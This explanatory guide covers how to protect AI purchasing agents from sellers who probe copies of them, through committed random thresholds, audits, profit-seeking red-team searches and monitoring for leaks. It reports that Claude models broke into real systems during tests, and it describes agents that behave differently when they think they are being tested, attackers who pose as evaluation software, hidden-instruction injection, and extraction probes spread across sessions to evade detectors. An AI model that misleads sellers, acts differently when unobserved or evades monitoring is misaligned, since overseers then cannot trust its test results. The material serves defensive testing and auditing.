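Logs of real deals show what the agent did, so overseers don't have to assume that it behaves the same way in tests. But logs cover only situations that have come up, and overseers can read them only after any harm has been done.

Software can check every recorded price against posted terms, but judging whether an agent misled a seller takes longer, so an auditor may have to review only a sample. Suppose an agent misled sellers in ten of 10,000 deals. An auditor who reads 1,000 records chosen at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of those deals. Reading about 2,600 raises the chance to 95%.

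A search can also miss records that nobody knew were relevant. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While collecting material for METR, it discovered a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe.

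In all four incidents, Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Similarly, a bargaining agent that behaves more freely when it thinks nothing is at stake could mistake a real offer for a test and commit its principal to a deal it would otherwise have refused.

Random thresholds make ordinary logs harder to interpret. If an agent refused a price of $70 in one deal and accepted $80 in another, it may have followed its odds correctly, or it may have favoured the second seller. An auditor who can recalculate each draw can tell which happened.

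Suppose a server uses a secret key to calculate the threshold for each real deal. Before the month begins, it publishes a hash of the key, which commits it to that key without revealing it. At the end of the month, it stops using the key and gives it to the auditor. The auditor checks the key against the hash, recalculates every threshold and compares it with the offer and the recorded answer. If the threshold for one purchase was $76, the agent should have accepted $75 and refused $80. A single wrong answer shows a fault, whereas an auditor without the key would need hundreds of deals to detect that the agent's odds of accepting were wrong.

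The operator could still cheat by generating thousands of keys and publishing the fingerprint of the one whose draws it likes best. To prevent this, the server should combine the key with a public random number generated only after the fingerprint is published. It should also number purchases in order as they open, before any offers arrive. Then the operator can't pick a convenient number for a favoured seller, and gaps in the sequence show that records are missing.

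This kind of audit works only if the server calculates its draws from a key. A device that generates random numbers from electronic noise hides them from probers just as well, but an auditor can't recalculate them. The auditor could check whether the agent accepted $80 about as often as it should have over a month, but not whether it treated any particular seller correctly.

Overseers can also use the key to detect leaks. A seller who knows only the odds will sometimes ask too much and sometimes too little. If one seller's offers are within a few cents of the threshold for 20 purchases in a row, someone has probably given that seller the key or the thresholds.

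### Limiting secrecy to price

A developer can also limit what the agent keeps secret. The agent may decline to discuss its principal's price limit or to respond to an unverified offer, but otherwise it should behave in a test as it would in a real deal. An overseer can then use ordinary fictional scenarios to check whether the agent makes up rival offers, follows hidden instructions or tries to buy something illegal.

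The pricing code should enforce this boundary. It can reject an unverified price and let the language model continue the conversation. If the agent ended the conversation at the first unverified price, the overseer couldn't see how it would have behaved later. According to Ryan, Anthropic recommends testing longer conversations because a model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth. Enforcing the boundary in code also means developers don't have to train the model to be evasive in tests, a habit that might spread to subjects other than price.

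The boundary isn't always clear. A regulator may have good reason to ask whether an agent pays small shops less than large chains, even though that is a question about price. The auditor can answer it from completed deals, or by testing the pricing code with invented buyers, without learning any current buyer's limit. Conversely, an agent that discusses everything except price will still give sellers some clues, as the shopping dialogues showed, and trying to remove them all will also make the agent harder to test.

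## Choosing a defence and testing whether it works

The right defence depends on who the sellers are and what they can get hold of, because each defence fails in a different situation. A published limit loses deals with sellers who don't read it, and refusing hypothetical offers stops working once a prober can forge binding ones.

The table collects the earlier results for an item that is worth $100 to the buyer and costs the seller $40. A seller without a copy thinks the value could be anywhere from $40 to $120, so it asks $80. The prober has a full copy of the agent and knows the agent's rule.

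| Defence | Buyer keeps from a prober | Deals completed with a prober | Deals completed with a seller who always asks $80 | Probes needed to defeat it | What an auditor can verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accepts any price below $100) | $1 | All | All | 7 | The agent's limit, from its code or a few tests |
| Published, binding limit of $60 | $40 | All | None | No number is enough while the limit binds | Every answer, from the terms and payment records |
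| Hidden random threshold with a 10% margin for $60 | $40 | All | 45% | 7, if the copy contains the draw | Every draw, once the server releases its key |
| Refusing hypothetical offers | $20 | All | All | 7, if the prober can forge binding offers | Price decisions, but only with reserved access or real purchases |
| Value kept out, principal decides above $60 | $20 | All | All | 6, if the approval server answers test questions | What the agent does with its $60, and past approvals |
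| Value kept out, server forwards 70% of requests above $60 | $40 | All | 70% | 6, if the approval server answers test questions | The same, plus the server's code |

The best defence depends on how many sellers know the agent's rule. A seller who always asks $80 leaves the buyer $20 if the deal goes through. The published limit earns the buyer $40 from each seller who knows it and nothing from the rest. Keeping the value out and considering every request earns $20 from every seller, so it is better unless more than half of them know the limit.

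Forwarding only 70% of requests earns $40 from sellers who know the rule and an average of $14 from those who ask $80 regardless. It earns more than considering every request once about 23% of sellers know the rule. It also earns more than the random threshold, which earns $9 from the sellers who ask $80. Forwarding 70% of requests works only while sellers remain unsure what the item is worth.

The table leaves out an agent that refuses $65 in probes and accepts it in real deals. Such an agent would score well on these measures, but it would mislead honest sellers and make its own test results useless.

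### A decision procedure

These figures assume that the principal knows the seller's cost, can enforce a limit and can keep secrets outside the agent. The principal can check these assumptions in four steps.

1. Find out what kind of copy a prober could get. If sellers can reach the model only through a hosted service, the provider can mark binding offers, and the agent can refuse to discuss any other price. The principal should still keep its value out of the prompt, because outsiders can often recover a system prompt by asking the right questions, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). If sellers can get the full weights and code, they can forge any marker. The principal then has to rely on things outside the agent, such as a payment account, a key server or a person who approves deals.
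2. Check whether the principal can bind itself. If going over the limit would cost it a deposit or a valuable reputation, it can publish the limit. Otherwise sellers will hold out for more, and it should keep the value out of the agent instead.
3. Estimate the range of sellers' costs. If the range is narrow, a limit slightly above it loses few deals. If costs could be anywhere from $0 to $100, the best limit for a $100 item earns the buyer the same on average as hiding its value, but it loses half the deals. Hiding the value is therefore better for an item the principal really needs, while a firm limit suits one that many sellers offer.
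4. Decide how closely someone has to be able to check the agent. If an auditor must be able to explain every refusal, the principal should use published terms or pricing code that the auditor can read. Random thresholds then need a key that the auditor can check later, and an agent that refuses hypothetical offers needs a separate route for audits.

None of the defences works when sellers have a full copy of the agent, the principal can't bind itself and nobody is available to approve deals. The principal then has to rely on competition between sellers. The agent can collect prices from several of them and buy from the cheapest.

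### Three kinds of agent

A consumer shopping agent usually runs on a hosted model, so a retailer can test the model but doesn't have the shopper's prompt. An individual shopper has no reputation for firmness and won't put down a deposit to buy headphones. Retailers' costs are uncertain, but their rivals' prices are easy to find.

The provider should make refusing hypothetical offers the default for all its customers, since an agent stands out if it is the only one that refuses. The agent should compare several retailers and ask the shopper to approve anything above a modest amount. The prompt should leave out the shopper's maximum price and any personal details the purchase doesn't require.

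Liu measured how much a language model loses in a negotiation when it reveals its limit. Liu added a statement of the limit to the agent's first message, visible only to the scripted counterparty. In negotiations that ended in a deal both with and without the statement, two models lost 0.30 and 0.32 of the surplus that a careful agent could have reached. Liu also tested six kinds of pressure from the counterparty. Instructions hidden in its messages did the most harm, raising the share of negotiations in which the agent breached a duty to its principal by 16 percentage points. False deadlines made almost no difference. Any message a shopping agent reads from a retailer could contain hidden instructions, so ordinary code should check every payment.

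Companies are better able to commit. *Who Should Know What?* notes that Walmart already automates negotiations with suppliers. Such an agent negotiates with the same suppliers repeatedly, so the company can build a reputation for keeping to its limits. It can also estimate suppliers' costs from past bids and material prices. But suppliers have a lot to gain from testing a copy of the agent, so the company should assume that one of them will eventually get one, perhaps from a former employee or a shared software vendor.

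For routine purchases, the company should publish a limit for each category and have its payment system enforce it. For unusual items, where it knows less about costs, it can require approval for high prices and forward only a fixed share of requests. Its auditors can check both arrangements and should confirm that the published limits aren't a fixed share of what each item is worth to the company.

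If an agent's weights are public, anyone can run it on their own machines as often as they like. The developer never sees the queries, and no secret marker can distinguish real offers from tests. Someone testing a copy still lacks the principal's prompt and data, so those have to stay private.

A company shouldn't fine-tune a public model on its own purchase records, because the survey of agent security describes attacks that recover training data from deployed models. The safest arrangement is a published limit that a payment account enforces. If the principal can't bind itself to a limit, it can keep its value with an approver, or use random thresholds if a separate server holds the key. The one advantage of public weights here is that sellers and auditors can inspect the model without asking for access.

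### An attacker that seeks only profit

Any of these arrangements can fail because of a careless prompt, a server that answers too many queries or a manager who makes exceptions. The principal should therefore have someone attack the whole system before a seller does.

The best template for such a test is *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), which used GPT-5.2 as the attacker against six target models in four simple economic games. The search started with an ordinary prompt telling the attacker to maximise its own payoff. In each of five rounds, it generated three variants of every remaining prompt, played each variant against the target several times and kept the four that earned most. The search used only the attacker's average profit, without a list of known attacks or a second model to judge the conversations.

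This is close to what a prober with a copy does, because the target started every game afresh and the attacker could try many approaches before the one that counted. The researchers then tested the best prompt and the original in 20 new games each and compared the results.

In the game most like the running example, the attacker wanted to rent a computer chip for a day. The rental was worth $80 to the attacker and cost the target $40 to provide. In another game, the two sides divided 100 points, and each needed 30 to break even. In both games, an agreement created a surplus of 40, and both sides got nothing if they failed to agree.

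| Target | Attacker's average surplus in the rental game, before the search | After the search | Target's average surplus from dividing 100 points, under attack | After hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.10 | 60.26 | −25.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.65 | 48.75 | −24.45 | 5.00 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.55 | 48.50 | −17.85 | 1.55 |
| GLM-4.6 | 24.80 | 45.25 | −15.25 | 4.10 |
| Kimi-K2 | 19.68 | 40.50 | −2.40 | 5.70 |
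| GPT-5.2 | 17.85 | 36.75 | −13.10 | 9.30 |

An attacker that earns more than the 40 available to split must have talked the target into a losing deal. This happened to five of the six targets in the rental game. A coherent agent never accepts such a deal, and a few lines of code that reject any price below cost would have prevented it. GPT-5.2's result is closer to the problem of a counterparty predicting how the agent will behave. As a seller, it avoided losing money on average but kept at most 3.25 of the 40.

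The search also increased the attacker's profit against every target in the other two games, an auction and a game about funding a shared project. The winning prompts relied mostly on negotiating tactics. Some attackers repeatedly asked for the seller's lowest price, or claimed that another supplier was cheaper. Others posed as the software running an evaluation and warned that haggling would lower the seller's score. Wang and colleagues don't report how much each tactic contributed.

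To harden the targets, the researchers took each target's worst games, had the target model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and added the rules to its prompt. All six targets then made a profit from dividing the points, but the best averaged 9.30, compared with the 20 it would have received from an even split.

The hardened targets also faced the same attacker as before, which had no chance to adapt to the new rules. Wang and colleagues mention only preliminary evidence that most of them withstand a fresh search, and say that a minority of cases need more rounds of attack and hardening.

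### Adapting the test to a bargaining agent

When testing an agent's defences, the principal should still reward the attacker only for profit, but should tell it exactly how the defence works before the search starts. If the agent uses a random threshold, the principal should tell the attacker the probabilities but keep the key secret. The principal should run a new search after every change to the defence.

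The attacker should also be good at using what it learns. Cosentino and colleagues found that ordinary models often fail to profit from knowing the other side's preferences, so an agent could pass a test against one of them and still be easy to exploit. One attacker should be a simple program that finds the agent's limit by binary search and asks for that price, and another should be a model trained to bargain. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained buyer with 30 billion parameters scored 0.70 on the paper's measure of bargaining success against a seller desperate for a deal, while GPT-5.4, the strongest proprietary model in the comparison, scored 0.38.

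Each attacker needs unlimited resets and a fixed number of probes. Running the test with 10, 100 and 10,000 probes shows whether extra probing increases the attacker's profit. With a published limit of $60, an attacker that earns $20 with 10 probes should still earn $20 with 10,000. If it earns $35 instead, it has found a way around the limit, perhaps by adding a delivery fee or persuading an approver to make an exception. The test therefore has to include the approval server, the payment account and the people who can overrule the agent.

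The principal should run the same attacks against an undefended agent and test both agents against ordinary sellers. In the running example, the published limit raises the buyer's surplus from $1 to $40 against a prober, but lowers it from $20 to nothing against a seller who always asks $80. If the other sellers never read the limit, it raises the buyer's average surplus only when probers make up more than about a third of sellers.

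For the ordinary sellers, the principal can borrow the method of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*. A program sets every price and answer for the counterparty, and a language model only puts them into words. Each of 13 models played the same 1,800 negotiations, so differences in the results came from the agents and not from differences between opponents. In a third of the negotiations, no price suited both sides, which also tests whether an agent walks away when it should.

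In a version for business purchases, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592 over 192 negotiations, compared with $48,776 for the best simple program, but it still missed 29% of the available profit. A company could run the same kind of test on its procurement agent with and without a defence, using its own catalogue.

If the developer responds to a failed test by training the agent to make more money, it should then check the agent's honesty again, because this kind of training made agents less honest in a study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues.

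### Signs of failure

Sellers may find weaknesses that the test missed, so the principal should keep watching real deals. The clearest warning is a run of offers just below a number that sellers aren't supposed to know.

Suppose offers from honest sellers are spread evenly over the $20 below a principal's secret maximum. About one in 20 should then fall within a dollar of it. If five out of 20 do, the chance that this is a coincidence is only about 0.3%. Ordinary prices cluster at round numbers, so a secret maximum of $97.30 makes this check more reliable than one of $100. (Offers at exactly a published limit are a sign that the limit is working.)

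A seller that grows tougher as the deadline approaches may also be showing that it knows how far the agent will go. *Who Should Know What?* reports that GPT-5.1 used its last chance to make an offer in 56.7% of six-message negotiations when each side knew the other's value, compared with 16.7% when each knew only that some profitable price existed. When the values were known, about 76% of these last offers demanded a larger share than the offer before, compared with 40% when they were not.

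A hosted provider can look for unusual sessions, such as many conversations that are identical except for the price, but it could easily miss a search for a fixed limit. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) compared batches of 1,500 queries with normal traffic. Its method raised false alarms in only 0.3% of normal batches, but caught only 59% of attacks that made up 5% of a batch. A seven-probe search for a fixed limit would make up less than 0.5% of a batch that size.

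*Let Them Steal* (2026) found that a prober can also delay detection by dividing its questions among sessions, if the detection method scores each session separately. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) adds that monitoring single accounts misses campaigns spread over many accounts, and that a customer benchmarking a model can look just like an attacker. Monitoring is more useful against someone who needs 10,000 probes to map a random threshold, but the developer has no sessions to monitor if the model's weights are public.

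A falling deal rate can mean that a defence is making the principal lose good deals, as added noise did in Rani's simulations. It can also mean that sellers have learned the agent's limit and are testing whether the principal will give in. The principal can tell these apart by looking at the refused offers. If most came from sellers who had never read the terms, the defence is probably too strict or too hard to find. If the same sellers keep returning with prices slightly above the limit, they are probably holding out.

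The principal should track the average surplus per negotiation, counting failed deals as zero, along with the deal rate, because terms can worsen while the deal rate holds steady or rises. When GPT-5.1 was given exact values instead of being told only that a profitable price existed, it reached agreement in 93.3% of four-message negotiations instead of 70%, but the deals became much less even, and their average balance score fell from 0.84 to 0.24. Zhang and colleagues found that models that closed at least 97% of possible deals kept anywhere from 52% to 69% of the surplus.

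The agent's answers in tests should match those in its live logs. To check this, the principal can replay each real offer to a copy, after the same conversation and with the same random draw, and compare its answer with the logged one. The pricing code should give the same answer every time. If it doesn't, someone may have changed the code or the limit, or the live agent may have used information that the copy lacked.

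The language model's replies vary, so the principal has to compare how often it does things like hint at a limit. The principal should also send the copy the same offers with and without a notice that this is an evaluation. If the notice changes the prices the agent accepts, a seller can send the same notice to influence the agent, and the agent's earlier test results don't reliably predict what it does in real deals.
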